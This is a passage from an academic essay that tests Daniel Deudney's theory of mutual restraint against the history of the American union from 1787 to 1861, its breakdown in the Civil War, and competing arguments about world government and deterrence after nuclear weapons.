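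More seriously, this kind of enforcement, like Nixon's compliance with the Supreme Court, depends on a single political community. Americans shared a language, similar laws and the memory of a war they had fought together, yet Hamilton still warned that no government could always control feuds that spread through a whole nation. Federalist Nos. 15 and 16 are therefore compatible with negarchy among the American states but offer much less support for it among rival nuclear powers.

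### Peace pact, fiscal-military state or nation

Historians disagree about what kind of union the founders meant to create. David Hendrickson argued in *Peace Pact* (2003) that the Constitution's main purpose was to keep the states from becoming a second Europe, with rival alliances, standing armies and wars. On this view, the founders were dealing with a problem of international relations, and Hamilton described their central fear in his essays on disunion. This interpretation fits closely with Deudney's 1995 account of the union.

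Max Edling reached a different conclusion in *A Revolution in Favor of Government*, also from 2003. He placed the Constitution in the history of European state-building and argued that its supporters wanted what historians call a fiscal-military state, a government able to tax, borrow and fight like its rivals. They had to make it inconspicuous because Americans hated taxes and feared armies.

A third group emphasises the creation of a nation. The legal scholar Akhil Amar argued in *America's Constitution* (2005) that ratification turned the peoples of separate states into one sovereign people, after which no state had a right to leave. But he too explains the union largely by the need for defence, comparing it with the 1707 union of England and Scotland, which removed a land border that armies could cross.

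The private views of Hamilton and Madison lend some support to the second and third interpretations. Levy notes that both men wanted more centralisation than they admitted in the essays. Hamilton had proposed to the Convention that the national government appoint state governors, and Madison wanted Congress to be able to veto any state law. The Convention adopted neither idea. *The Federalist* is therefore better evidence of what they thought would persuade New Yorkers than of what they wanted.

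More recent work has narrowed the gap between the interpretations. In *Perfecting the Union* (2021), Edling argued that the Constitution put the national government in charge of foreign and interstate affairs and left most domestic government to the states, which brings him closer to Hendrickson. Jonathan Gienapp has shown that the founding generation had not settled whether Americans were one people or several. Gregory Ablavsky adds in *The Savage Constitution* (2014) that conflict with Native American nations did much to win support for a stronger government. Georgia, which feared a war with the Creeks, ratified unanimously. The union kept peace among the states, but it also made them more dangerous to peoples outside it.

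Hendrickson probably gives the best account of why many Americans feared disunion, and Edling of what they built to prevent it. Together, these accounts are awkward for Deudney, because the states accepted limits on their own armies but also created a centre that could tax their citizens and raise an army of its own. A union that relied on mutual prohibitions and kept its centre almost unarmed would lack some of the powers Hamilton considered indispensable.

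## The American union of 1787–1861 and its breakdown

The federal government could raise an army, but Congress kept it tiny for most of the next seventy years, and most of the country's armed men answered to the states. Deudney calls this order the Philadelphian system, after the city where the Constitutional Convention met, to contrast it with the Westphalian system of sovereign states that developed in Europe. It is his main historical example of negarchy. It is also the hardest test of whether mutual restraint can last, because it ended in a civil war that killed about 700,000 soldiers.

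In *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney argues that the union was neither a state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence, nor a state system, because its members had too little autonomy. South Carolina could not lawfully make a treaty with Britain, or tax goods from Georgia without Congress's consent. But the union could not give orders to a governor. When Kentucky charged Willis Lago, a free Black man, with helping an enslaved woman escape, Ohio's governor refused to hand him over. The Supreme Court ruled in March 1861 that the governor had a duty to surrender Lago, but that the federal government could not force him to.

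Legal history gives Deudney some support. Basile (2025) argues in *The Splintering of American Public Law* that early American constitutional law blended with the law of nations in a wider "public law". This law aimed to govern the sovereign itself and relied partly on political bodies outside the courts. The two fields separated only after the Civil War. American lawyers before 1861 therefore did not draw the line between domestic and international order where later international relations theorists did.

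### How the parts restrained one another

Deudney follows the republican writers in placing sovereignty in the people, but politicians of the time spoke more loosely. Craninckx (2023), in *A More Perfect Union*, quotes Deudney's remark that "it was customary to speak of the states retaining sovereignty in certain spheres". In the decades before the Civil War, two doctrines challenged that of *The Federalist*. Calhoun held that the people of each state were separately sovereign, while the Massachusetts senator Daniel Webster and other nationalists gave final authority to a national majority. The union had no judge whom both camps would accept to decide who was sovereign.

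The United States also divided its armed force between militias and a small professional force. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding the Creation of the U.S. Armed Forces* (2007) traces this to the Revolution, when Americans combined two strands of English opinion. Radical Whigs distrusted any regular army in a free society and relied on militias. Moderate Whigs wanted a small professional force as well, because part-time soldiers alone could not beat a professional enemy.

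Under this arrangement, the union usually needed the states' cooperation to use force on a large scale. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rose against a federal whiskey tax in 1794, George Washington sent nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states, more than three times the strength of the whole federal army, and the rising collapsed. But in 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut, who opposed the war with Britain, refused to put their militias under federal command, and the union fought without them.

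Militias could also discourage a seizure of power. In February 1801 the House of Representatives deadlocked over the presidential election, and supporters of Thomas Jefferson feared that their opponents would install someone else. The governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia prepared to call out their militias. The House chose Jefferson on the 36th ballot. It is hard to know how much the preparations mattered, but this is about as close as the country came to using the militia as Madison had envisioned.

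The militia depended on armed citizens, and a 1792 law required nearly every free white man from 18 to 44 to enrol and bring his own musket. From 1808 Congress also spent $200,000 a year on weapons for the states, so the federal government was helping to arm a force meant to check its own power. An article from the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, dates the decline of the compulsory militia to the Jacksonian era, the 1830s and 1840s. Volunteer companies, which chose their own members and often their own uniforms, took over much of its role.

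The last restraint was a balance between North and South. Each state has two senators, so each section could block any national law as long as free and slave states were equal in number. Weingast, in *American Civil War Project*, calls this the balance rule. By 1796 there were eight states on each side, and he argues that Congress then admitted new ones in pairs until 1850. The pairing was looser than he suggests, since Ohio entered as a free state in 1803 and no slave state matched it until Louisiana in 1812. The American Yawp's *The Sectional Crisis* says that Americans at first paid little attention to the pattern and began to treat it as a matter of national security only around 1820.

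This balance was an informal practice of Congress that the Constitution did not require. The South came to value it more than the checks Publius had designed between branches and between levels of government.

### Madison's arithmetic

In *Federalist* No. 46, Madison compared a federal army with a militia of nearly half a million under local officers. He assumed that no country can support more than one soldier per hundred inhabitants, and so put the largest possible federal army at 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. Those figures imply a population of 2.5 to 3 million, and the militia would have outnumbered such an army by between 17 and 20 to one.

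His population figure was low. The census of 1790 counted 3.9 million people, nearly 700,000 of them enslaved, and one per cent of that is 39,000. The militia would still have had an advantage of almost 13 to one. The army Congress actually maintained was far below either ceiling, except in wartime:

| Year | Federal army (approximate) | Population (millions) | Madison's ceiling of 1 per cent | Army as share of population |
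|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | 700 | 3.9 | 39,000 | 0.02% |
| 1814, war with Britain | 38,000 | 8.4 | 84,000 | 0.45% |
| 1830 | 6,000 | 12.9 | 129,000 | 0.05% |
| 1848, war with Mexico | 47,000 | 22 | 220,000 | 0.2% |
| 1860 | 16,000 | 31.4 | 314,000 | 0.05% |

After both wars, Congress cut the army back within a few years. By 1860 the militia rolls listed about three million men, or nearly 190 for every federal soldier, though many had never drilled and some states had not updated their rolls for decades.

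On numbers alone, Madison was more right than he expected, but numbers overstate the militia's strength. In August 1814, about 4,500 British regulars routed a larger American force, most of it militia, at Bladensburg outside Washington. A federal army of 30,000 professionals might have done much better against half a million farmers than the ratio of 17 to one suggests.

His ceiling on the size of an army also failed in the end. In the spring of 1865 the Union army had about a million men, more than 4 per cent of the population of the states that had stayed loyal. Railways, factories and paper money let a government support a far larger force than an eighteenth-century government could. Deudney's theory is about this sort of change in material context, and the change removed one of the premises of the restraint he admires.

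Madison's most important assumption was that a federal attack on one state would alarm all of them and unite their militias against the federal government. In 1861 the states divided, and their militias became the core of two opposing armies.

### From Missouri to Fort Sumter

The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* describes a major sectional crisis about every ten years between 1789 and 1861. Most people thought disunion would mean war, so the threat of force was always present in American politics. Pierce Butler of South Carolina said in 1787 that the sections differed in interests and character as much as Russia and Turkey.

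**Missouri, 1819–1821.** When Missouri applied for statehood, there were eleven free and eleven slave states. The House, where the more populous North had a majority, voted to restrict slavery in Missouri, but the Senate refused. Congress then admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one, and barred slavery from the rest of the Louisiana Purchase north of latitude 36°30′. The compromise preserved the balance in the Senate and showed that the two sections were still willing to bargain. But it also drew a border between them across land that neither had yet settled. Jefferson called the dispute a "fire bell in the night". LaCroix (2024) quotes the phrase when comparing that period's constitutional conflicts with today's.

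**Nullification, 1832–1833.** South Carolina depended on exporting cotton and resented federal tariffs on imports. In November 1832 a state convention declared the tariffs void within the state from the following February and threatened to secede if the government used force. The governor raised some 25,000 volunteers, about four times as many men as the federal army had. President Andrew Jackson declared that disunion by armed force was treason, reinforced the forts at Charleston and asked Congress for authority to collect the duties by force. Congress granted this authority and lowered the tariff at the same time. South Carolina withdrew its nullification of the tariff and, to save face, nullified the law authorising force.

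Several things restrained both sides. South Carolina's volunteers made coercion difficult, and Jackson would have needed other states' men to defeat them. No other state joined South Carolina, and Madison, then over eighty, rejected the doctrine that one state could veto a national law. Tariffs were also easy to compromise on, because legislators could agree on a rate between the two proposed. But no institution had settled who decides when a state and the union disagree, and cutting the tariff could not settle that question.

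**The Compromise of 1850.** The United States gained a vast territory by defeating Mexico in 1848. California then asked to enter as a free state, when there were fifteen free states and fifteen slave states and no new slave state was ready to balance it. Texas meanwhile claimed much of New Mexico and threatened to take it with troops. Congress admitted California, left the question of slavery in Utah and New Mexico to their settlers, paid Texas $10 million to give up its claim, and passed a harsh new law on the return of people who had escaped slavery. Bargaining had worked again, but free states now outnumbered slave states in the Senate. The historian David Potter called the result an armistice because different majorities had passed the separate parts.

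The fugitive law also weakened the states' control over their own affairs. The slave states usually wanted a weak central government, but they had asked for a strong one to return people who escaped slavery. Touro's *Conflict, Disaggregation, Civil War* explains that the law penalised officials who interfered with a return and paid judges more for sending a person into slavery than for setting that person free. Many northerners refused to comply. Wisconsin's supreme court declared the law unconstitutional in 1854, and in the same year federal troops lined the streets of Boston while marshals took Anthony Burns back to Virginia.

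**Kansas, 1854–1861.** In 1854 Congress repealed the Missouri Compromise line and let the settlers of Kansas and Nebraska decide about slavery. Thousands of armed Missourians crossed into Kansas to vote in its first legislative election, and the territory soon had two rival governments, each with its own militias. The historian Dale Watts counted 56 political killings there by 1861. This was the first anarchy, anarchy among individuals, which the union had been built to prevent. Federal troops contained some of the fighting, but their commander, the president, openly favoured one side.

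The Supreme Court made matters worse in 1857, when it ruled against Dred Scott, an enslaved man who had sued for his freedom, and held that Congress had no power to keep slavery out of any territory. Judicial limits on the legislature are a standard republican restraint, but this ruling prohibited the kind of compromise that had ended the Missouri crisis, and many northerners regarded the judges as partisans of the South.

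*Beyond States* (Green, 2023) argues that the most important struggles over statehood and union in this period concerned federal territories, and the role of Kansas fits this argument. The Constitution balanced the states against the federal government, but a territory was neither, and whoever controlled Congress could shape the states that territories would become.

**Secession and war, 1860–1861.** Minnesota and Oregon had entered as free states in 1858 and 1859, which left the slave states outnumbered eighteen to fifteen. In November 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency on a promise to stop slavery from spreading, with about 40 per cent of the vote and no electoral votes from the states that later formed the Confederacy. South Carolina seceded in December, and six more states followed before Lincoln took office in March. Delegates from 21 states met in Washington in February to negotiate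 a settlement but failed. Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently protected slavery in the states where it existed, but none of the seven seceded states returned.

That offer shows how completely trust had broken down. If the seceding states had stayed, their senators could have blocked most of what Lincoln wanted in 1861. But a written guarantee could not remove their fear of what a growing free-state majority would do later, and a side that expects to grow steadily weaker has a reason to fight early.

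The division of armed force between the states and the federal government, which had discouraged war in 1833, made war possible in 1861. Southern militias seized federal forts and arsenals while most of the 16,000 federal soldiers were scattered across the West. Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter, in Charleston harbour, on 12 April. Lincoln called on the states for 75,000 militiamen. Northern governors offered more men than he had asked for, the governors of Kentucky and Missouri refused, and four more states joined the Confederacy rather than fight it.

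### The dead

For more than a century, historians put military deaths in the Civil War at about 620,000, based on army records that were incomplete, especially on the Confederate side. In 2011 the demographic historian J. David Hacker compared censuses from before and after the war to estimate how many men were missing. His estimate was about 750,000, with a range of 650,000 to 850,000. The Gazelle's *Institutional Design and the U.S. Civil War* (2015) uses his central figure. In 2024 Joan Barceló, Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues used full census records instead of samples and put the total at about 698,000.

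That is roughly 2.2 per cent of the population in 1860, not far below the share that Germany lost in the First World War. Disease killed more of the soldiers than combat did. These totals exclude civilians, including the many freed people who died of hunger and sickness in and around army camps. No one has a reliable count of those deaths.

### Why the union broke down

Slavery is the obvious first explanation for the union's breakdown. Mississippi cited it in the second sentence of its declaration of secession, and South Carolina's declaration complained at length about northern states that would not return fugitive slaves. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, a study of why some constitutions survive, concludes that American constitutional democracy had become self-enforcing by about 1800 except on this issue. A constitution is self-enforcing when everyone with the power to overthrow the rules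 does better by obeying them. This was no longer true of slaveholders once they believed that the rules would eventually take away their human property, which was worth some $3 billion by 1860, more than the country's railways and factories together.

Slavery was not failing economically. According to *The South cannot recede*, southern plantations and northern industry were both extraordinarily prosperous, and 1859 was the best year for cotton production on record. But slavery was as old as the union, so it alone doesn't explain why the union failed in 1861 rather than 1820.

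Westward expansion explains the timing better. Each new territory reopened the question of who would control the Senate, and migration and climate favoured the North. Deudney's notes cite Potter's "supreme paradox" of these years, that northern nationalists mostly resisted adding territory while southerners who denied that the union was a nation wanted to extend it in every direction. Deudney adds that after Minnesota and Oregon became states, the South seemed unable to recover its position without expanding into the Caribbean. Private armies from the United States had already tried to seize parts of Cuba and Nicaragua. On this explanation, the conflict still came from slavery, but the balance between North and South had kept it from turning violent.

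The Constitution had no provision on whether a state could leave the union. Esparza (2023), in *Falsehoods of Statehood*, argues that secession was lawful, because the treaty that joined England and Scotland in 1707 expressly merged two kingdoms into one and the Constitution contains nothing similar. Lincoln maintained that the union was perpetual. Citizens had to choose which of two authorities to obey, a problem that the Heritage Foundation's *A Federal Republic* treats as the central issue in the controversy. The lack of a rule probably made miscalculation easier, since many secessionists expected the North to let them go and many northerners thought the South was bluffing. A clear rule might have changed the bargaining, but it could hardly have made slaveholders content under a free-state majority, and the two sides would still have had to divide the territories under any agreed procedure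 for leaving.

Weaker foreign threats may also have contributed to the breakdown. Parent argues in *Uniting States* that fear of a common enemy is what holds voluntary unions together, and by 1860 the United States had no dangerous neighbour. William Seward, Lincoln's secretary of state, seems to have reasoned the same way. On 1 April 1861 he suggested reuniting the country by confronting Spain and France, and declaring war on them if necessary, but Lincoln ignored him. However, the union had survived for 46 years after the foreign threat fell in 1815. The worst foreign danger, in 1814, also divided Americans. New England's leaders met at Hartford to discuss their grievances, and some of their supporters called for secession.

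The account based on expansion fits Deudney's theory best. If security depends on several powers being able to check one another, a lasting shift in their relative strength should endanger it. But the theory does not predict this shift, which came from migration, birth rates and the conquest of Mexican land rather than from changes in weapons or in how easily the sections could attack each other.

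The theory should also predict trouble from slavery. Montesquieu had warned that a union's members should be of the same kind. In 1860, 57 per cent of South Carolina's people were enslaved, so the state hardly meets Deudney's definition of a republic. If he applies the definition strictly, the union broke down because about half its members were not republics. But then he cannot use the seventy years of peace before the war as evidence of what a union of republics can do.

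The theory is ambiguous about the effect of foreign threats. Distance from Europe made a loose union safe, and American Heritage's *Warfare State* recalls Hegel's view that a country so isolated could not become "a real State". But distance also made breaking up less risky. The theory is just as ambiguous about the right to leave, which protects members from the central government but also lets each of them threaten the others with secession.

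### After 1865

*From Pluribus to Unum* observes that violence has often settled disputes over where sovereignty lies, and the Civil War did so in the United States. In 1869 the Supreme Court ruled in *Texas v. White* that Texas had never legally left the union. New amendments abolished slavery, made everyone born in the country and subject to its jurisdiction a citizen, and forbade states to deny any person the equal protection of the laws. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Civil War* describes how the federal government formed state militia units into a huge national army and built close ties with railways and arms makers. *The Rise and Fall of Transcendent Constitutionalism in the Civil War Era* (Nicoletti 2020) reports that many jurists at the time feared the war would destroy federalism and leave a unitary sovereign.

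After the Civil War, the army shrank from a million men to about 27,000 by the late 1870s, roughly the same share of the population as in 1860. The federal government stopped using troops to protect Black voters in the South after 1877, and southern states later took away most of Black southerners' rights. The union had won the authority to decide whether states could secede, but for decades it did not use its power to restrain how states treated their own citizens.

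The states' military independence disappeared slowly. Congress turned the militia into the National Guard and brought it under federal standards in the early twentieth century. In September 1957 Arkansas's governor used the Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower sent in paratroopers and took command of the entire Arkansas Guard, about 10,000 men, with one order. Madison's counterweight to federal power no longer existed, and the federal government used its control of the Guard to protect the students from their state government.

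Deudney attributes the later growth of presidential power mainly to intensifying competition with the rest of the world. If he is right, the Civil War ended the states-union, but the large American state came from the world wars and the Cold War. Hamilton had predicted that dangerous rivals nearby would have this effect on any republic. The United States became more centralised as violence became more plentiful and rapid, which is awkward for Deudney's hypothesis that such violence favours federal-republican arrangements. He can answer with his distinction between what works and what governments choose, since a centralised state with thousands of nuclear warheads has not made Americans safe.

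### Must a states-union become a state or break up?

Other unions ended in similar ways. Switzerland's loose confederation fought a short civil war in 1847, with about a hundred deaths, and became a federal state the next year. Prussia destroyed the German Confederation in 1866 and then built a much tighter union under its own leadership. The Dutch Republic fell to a French invasion and a domestic revolution in 1795, and its successor adopted a unitary constitution. These cases give considerable support to the view that such unions are only a stage on the way to statehood.

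But these unions often lasted a long time, the Dutch one for more than two centuries and the old Swiss one for about five. Most kingdoms and empires of the period also ended in war or revolution, so a violent end is not peculiar to states-unions. The European Union, the nearest modern equivalent, has lasted for decades without becoming a state, and when Britain left in 2020 nobody considered using force to stop it. That is encouraging, although the American military presence in Europe has spared EU members much of the work of providing their own security.

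The Civil War shows that a states-union can fail catastrophically when its members disagree about something they will not compromise on and one side expects to lose its veto for good, though it doesn't establish a general law. Deudney concedes that the American system owed something to particular conditions of time and place, but maintains that it may be surprisingly relevant to nuclear governance. Cruz Marquis and Christopher Coyne reject the second claim because they think the system could not be successfully applied internationally, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*. The Americans of 1787 had far closer ties to one another than today's nuclear powers do, yet their union broke down after about seventy years.

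### Security for whom?

A more fundamental criticism is that the restraints protected some people by exposing others. Lieberman (2025) points out that when the Constitution took effect, enslaved people made up more than a sixth of the population and had no political rights, while their owners gained seats in the House because three-fifths of the enslaved population counted towards representation. That population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. The features that Deudney admires helped to keep them enslaved. Weingast's balance rule credibly assured slaveholders that the national government would not interfere with slavery. Southern militias supplied men for slave patrols, and when Nat Turner led a revolt in Virginia in 1831, federal troops marched to help the state suppress it.

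Native nations faced the same political order from outside. In a Boston Review discussion, the legal scholar Aziz Rana describes the Revolution as a settler revolt against both the British crown and threats from Native peoples, French Canadians and enslaved people. Another speaker in Boston Review says that in Jackson's era, Americans who dreaded state authority accepted it as "a sword against racial outsiders". The people the federal army fought did not see it as small, despite the figures in the table above. Rockwell (2025), in *War & the Administrative State, 1776–1900*, argues that a real and influential administrative state existed from the republic's earliest days, and that wars, many of them against Indigenous peoples, helped develop it.

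The nullification crisis shows how security inside the union was connected to insecurity outside it. In March 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and that two missionaries imprisoned under them should go free. Georgia ignored the ruling. Jackson did nothing to enforce it, though the following winter he threatened South Carolina with an army for defying federal law. His allies persuaded Georgia's governor to pardon the missionaries in January 1833, partly to keep Georgia from siding with South Carolina. The pardon removed a possible source of conflict within the union but left the Cherokee without the protection of the court's ruling. In 1838 some 7,000 soldiers, many of them state militia, began to drive the Cherokee west. About 4,000 of roughly 16,000 are thought to have died.

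Deudney notes the attacks on Native peoples and suggests that they might have modernised their defences if American expansion had been slower. But he also writes that the frontier let Americans satisfy their desire for land through "migration and purchase", and contrasts this with the popular imperialism of ancient Athens. That contrast is hard to defend because Native nations still held most of Louisiana after the United States bought it from France in 1803, and removing them took decades of coerced treaties and war.

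A better reply is that, in the theory's own terms, enslaved people lived under a hierarchy they could not restrain, and Native nations lived in anarchy beside a much stronger neighbour. Both conditions proved deadly, as the theory predicts. On this reading, mutual restraint protected the people it included, and the remedy is to include everyone. *Slavery Equality and the American Revolution* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025) addresses the related charge that slavery proved the founders never meant what they said, but the founders' sincerity matters less here than how the institutions worked.

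This reply is reasonable, but it understates how much protecting insiders depended on harming others. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia would probably not have agreed to the union in 1787 without guarantees for slavery, and their states' veto was one of the restraints that kept the peace. New land also let the North and the South grow for a time without fighting each other.

Abolitionists disagreed about whether the North should stay in the union. William Lloyd Garrison wanted it to leave what he considered a pact with slaveholders. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, came to oppose this. He argued in 1860 that dissolving the union would give the slave states more complete control over slavery and remove it from the influence of the northern states that opposed it. Events supported Douglass, since northern armies ended slavery within five years. But they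 did so by conquering the South, which the restraints of the Philadelphian system would have prevented while it lasted.

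## The argument that nuclear weapons require a new world order

The American union owed much of its safety to an ocean, which offers no protection from missiles. Deudney therefore asks which political arrangements preserve security and liberty once nuclear weapons exist. He calls this the nuclear-political question. It includes liberty because a government might control the weapons by controlling everyone. Deudney observes that people in this debate agree on virtually nothing except that the weapons are enormously destructive.

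### Repair, reform or revolution

Deudney sorts the answers into three schools. The repair school treats nuclear weapons as the latest in a series of military inventions, which states can handle with better strategy and better forces. Deudney's (2021) university syllabus, *Nuclear Weapons & World Politics*, assigns the strategist Colin Gray as the school's main representative. Gray wanted the United States to have a theory of how to win a nuclear war, and dismissed arms control as "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible".

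The reform school relies on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, and uses diplomacy and arms control to make deterrence more stable. Its members, including Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Thomas Schelling, would change what states do with their weapons but leave states in charge. The revolution school, to which Deudney belongs, holds that the system of states itself has to change and that nuclear weapons must be eliminated as completely as possible.

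Scholars often call the adoption of deterrence "the nuclear revolution", but Deudney classes it as a moderate reform. Craig classifies positions differently, counting strategists like Gray among the reformers. He also describes an answer that Deudney's scheme tends to obscure, which is that people might come to find nuclear war as unthinkable as slavery, without building any new institution. Craig objects that nothing would stop them from changing their minds again.

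Deudney thinks the repair school has had the most influence on the nuclear states. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) reports that the leading school of security studies among academics regards the effects of nuclear weapons as largely settled.

### The one-worldist argument

Nuclear one-worldism is Deudney's name for the revolutionary answer. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A few hundred nuclear weapons can destroy a large country's cities, and missiles can deliver them in less than an hour.
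2. No state can reliably stop such an attack, so none can protect its people by guarding its territory.
3. Each state's survival therefore depends on its rivals never starting a nuclear war, on purpose or by mistake.
4. Nothing guarantees this while the rivals are in anarchy, and the risk lasts as long as the weapons stay ready for use.
5. One large nuclear war could do damage from which civilisation might not recover.
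6. People therefore need a political order in which no state can start one.

The second premise comes from the political scientist John Herz. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he argued that states had earned their subjects' loyalty by surrounding them with a "hard shell" of defended territory, but that bombers and missiles could pass over it. In *Reclaiming nuclear politics?*, van Munster and Sylvest (2014) call Herz and several other writers nuclear realists. One of the others, the philosopher Günther Anders, wrote that the hydrogen bomb had made mankind as a whole "exterminable".

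In *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), however, Herz retracted some of his earlier ideas. Nationalism had proved stronger than he expected, and the great powers seemed unable to use their largest weapons. A state that cannot block an attack may still prevent one by threatening to retaliate, so the argument depends mainly on how much risk remains under the fourth premise. The conclusion also depends on a safe way to reach the new order. Craig points out that nuclear weapons help keep the present order stable, so dismantling that order could cause the war everyone wants to avoid.

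### The early proposals

The first one-worldists wrote before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb or a large arsenal. Most expected a nuclear war soon, and almost all wanted a world state.

In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), James Burnham, an American former Trotskyist, called for an American empire that would hold a monopoly on atomic weapons. If two powers had the weapons, he reasoned, each would fear a surprise attack and so have a reason to strike first. He thought it foolish to expect fear of retaliation to prevent this, because fear drives states to war, and he concluded that only a monopoly could. He thought a freely created world government would be the best monopolist, but he found almost no case in which separate peoples had united without conquest. Even the American states, for all they had in common, had secured their union through a civil war. That left the United States and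 the Soviet Union, the only states he considered strong enough to hold the monopoly.

Deudney summarises this as a plan to destroy the Soviet Union quickly and then form a world government. Burnham was more guarded in places. He wanted the United States to be ready for war at any moment, but also to win over other countries with loans and concessions, and he preferred communism to fall from within. Commentary's *The Communist Conspiracy* objected that, on Burnham's own account, the American monopoly could last only a few years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Burnham had thought that a full-scale war might be four or five years away but was very unlikely to be ten years away.

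Burnham accepted most of the one-worldist premises but argued for an empire, so the premises alone do not determine what should replace the present order.

A committee led by Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, wanted a democratic world state. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) gave this state power to tax, issue money, settle borders and approve migration laws. Voters would elect one delegate for every million people, so Americans would have chosen only about 6 per cent of the delegates. Member states could keep militias, within limits that the world government set.

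The committee tried hard to restrain this government. Seven Guardians would control its armed forces. No more than two could come from any one of nine world regions, and none could be serving officers. A Tribune of the People, from a different region than the president, would defend individuals and minorities in court. But the president would chair the Guardians, act as chief justice and appoint the sixty judges of the highest tribunal, though two-thirds of the legislature could veto an appointment. The Guardians could keep their strategic decisions secret, and member states had no right to secede. If the Guardians had ignored the courts, only lightly armed militias could have resisted them, whereas Madison had counted on militias being stronger than the central army.

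Minimal federalists proposed to reduce the danger by limiting a world state to a monopoly of nuclear weapons and the task of keeping peace among states. Burnham had already seen the difficulty, writing that "who controls the atom will control the world." A government that alone could destroy any city would be in a strong position in any dispute about the limits of its powers.

Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the period, thought a world state was necessary but not yet possible. People would first have to feel a loyalty to humanity comparable to their loyalty to their nations. *The nuclear condition in the twenty-first century* (Beardsworth, Behr and Luke, 2019) quotes his 1964 complaint that political thinking had fallen behind the conditions of the nuclear age. His position is consistent, but it gave governments no course of action to follow until a world state became possible.

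One-worldism probably had its greatest influence in the 1980s, through the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Under him, official Soviet Marxism came to treat the human species, not the working class, as the universal class whose interests came first. Deudney sees strong evidence that such ideas shaped Gorbachev's arms treaties with Ronald Reagan. But those treaties limited weapons and left states in charge, which makes them reforms by Deudney's definition.

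### Six reasons the case has grown stronger

Deudney lists six ways in which the argument has gained strength since the early proposals:

1. Scientists have found that a large nuclear war would damage the climate and the ozone layer, and so kill far more people than the explosions alone.
2. New historical evidence suggests that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came closer to nuclear war than people had realised.
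3. Accidents with weapons and warning systems make an unplanned explosion more likely than people used to think.
4. Research on human judgement suggests that leaders may blunder into a nuclear war and fail to limit it.
5. Terrorists, cults or criminals might obtain nuclear weapons.
6. Maintaining the arsenals has made governments more secretive and despotic.

Four of these points concern probability, and several rest on the same episodes, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence.

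Burning cities would produce soot, and the heat of the fires could lift it above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out. There it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. An attacker's own people could therefore starve even if the victim never fired back. Global Governance Forum's *Daniel Deudney on Humankind's Nuclear Predicament* (2023) summarises an interview in which Deudney compares nuclear weapons to boxes of dynamite in one's own house. The climate findings mean the explosion would also make the ground under the house unlivable.

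In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than two billion, assuming that international food trade stopped. The least certain step is how much soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated a small nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the result depended heavily on how much fuel there was to burn. A US National Academies review in 2025 found large uncertainties at every stage, from targeting to food supply.

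The evidence supports Deudney's claim that a large nuclear war could kill billions, though estimates of the death toll are imprecise. The evidence that it could cause human extinction is weaker. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, calls nuclear war an objective existential threat, but even in Xia's worst case Australia and New Zealand could probably still feed themselves. The world also has about 12,000 warheads today, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

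**Near misses.** In October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One of its officers later recalled that the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before others calmed him, although other veterans have doubted this account. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of its two hydrogen bombs from exploding. In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack, but officers checked the radars and satellites and found no sign of one.

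Deudney's syllabus includes two opposed interpretations of such cases. In 2014, Patricia Lewis and her colleagues at Chatham House, a London research institute, described 13 cases of near nuclear use and thought luck had played a large part in preventing it. In 2017, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais examined 37 episodes and credited prudence and good safeguards. The 1979 alarm fits both interpretations, since the warning system failed but the checks on it worked. False alarms happen, but nobody knows how much more would have had to go wrong before a launch.

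The Cuban crisis is much harder to explain away. A more recent case is from autumn 2022, when, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in Ukraine as high as 50 per cent if its forces around Kherson faced collapse. The forces withdrew in November, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon.

The evidence about non-state actors is weaker. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its nuclear efforts failed and it used nerve gas instead. Sagan argues in *The Great Debate* that terrorists will have more chances to steal or buy a bomb if more states own one. That is a good reason to guard nuclear material and limit the number of nuclear states, but existing governments can do both.

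Doyle argues in *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism* that nuclear-armed democracies have to violate parts of their constitutions to defend constitutional government. This is persuasive about the decision to launch, which an American president can take alone, but less so about the rest of government. Nixon had the power to order a launch in 1974 and still had to obey the Supreme Court.

### The case for deterrence

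Waltz thought that nuclear weapons prevent war because leaders attack when they expect to win quickly or lose little, and no leader can expect this if even a few warheads might land on their own cities. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain, and a small force that can survive a surprise attack is enough to threaten it. In 1981 he concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. He also warned that the prospect of a world government would lead groups to prepare for a civil war over who controlled it.

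Jervis was more cautious. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he argued that when each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, neither can win and a larger arsenal brings little advantage. He expected peace between the superpowers, few serious crises and a status quo that was hard to overturn. But he had spent much of his career studying how leaders misread each other, and he knew governments kept pursuing advantages he considered useless, so he thought deterrence needed careful policy.

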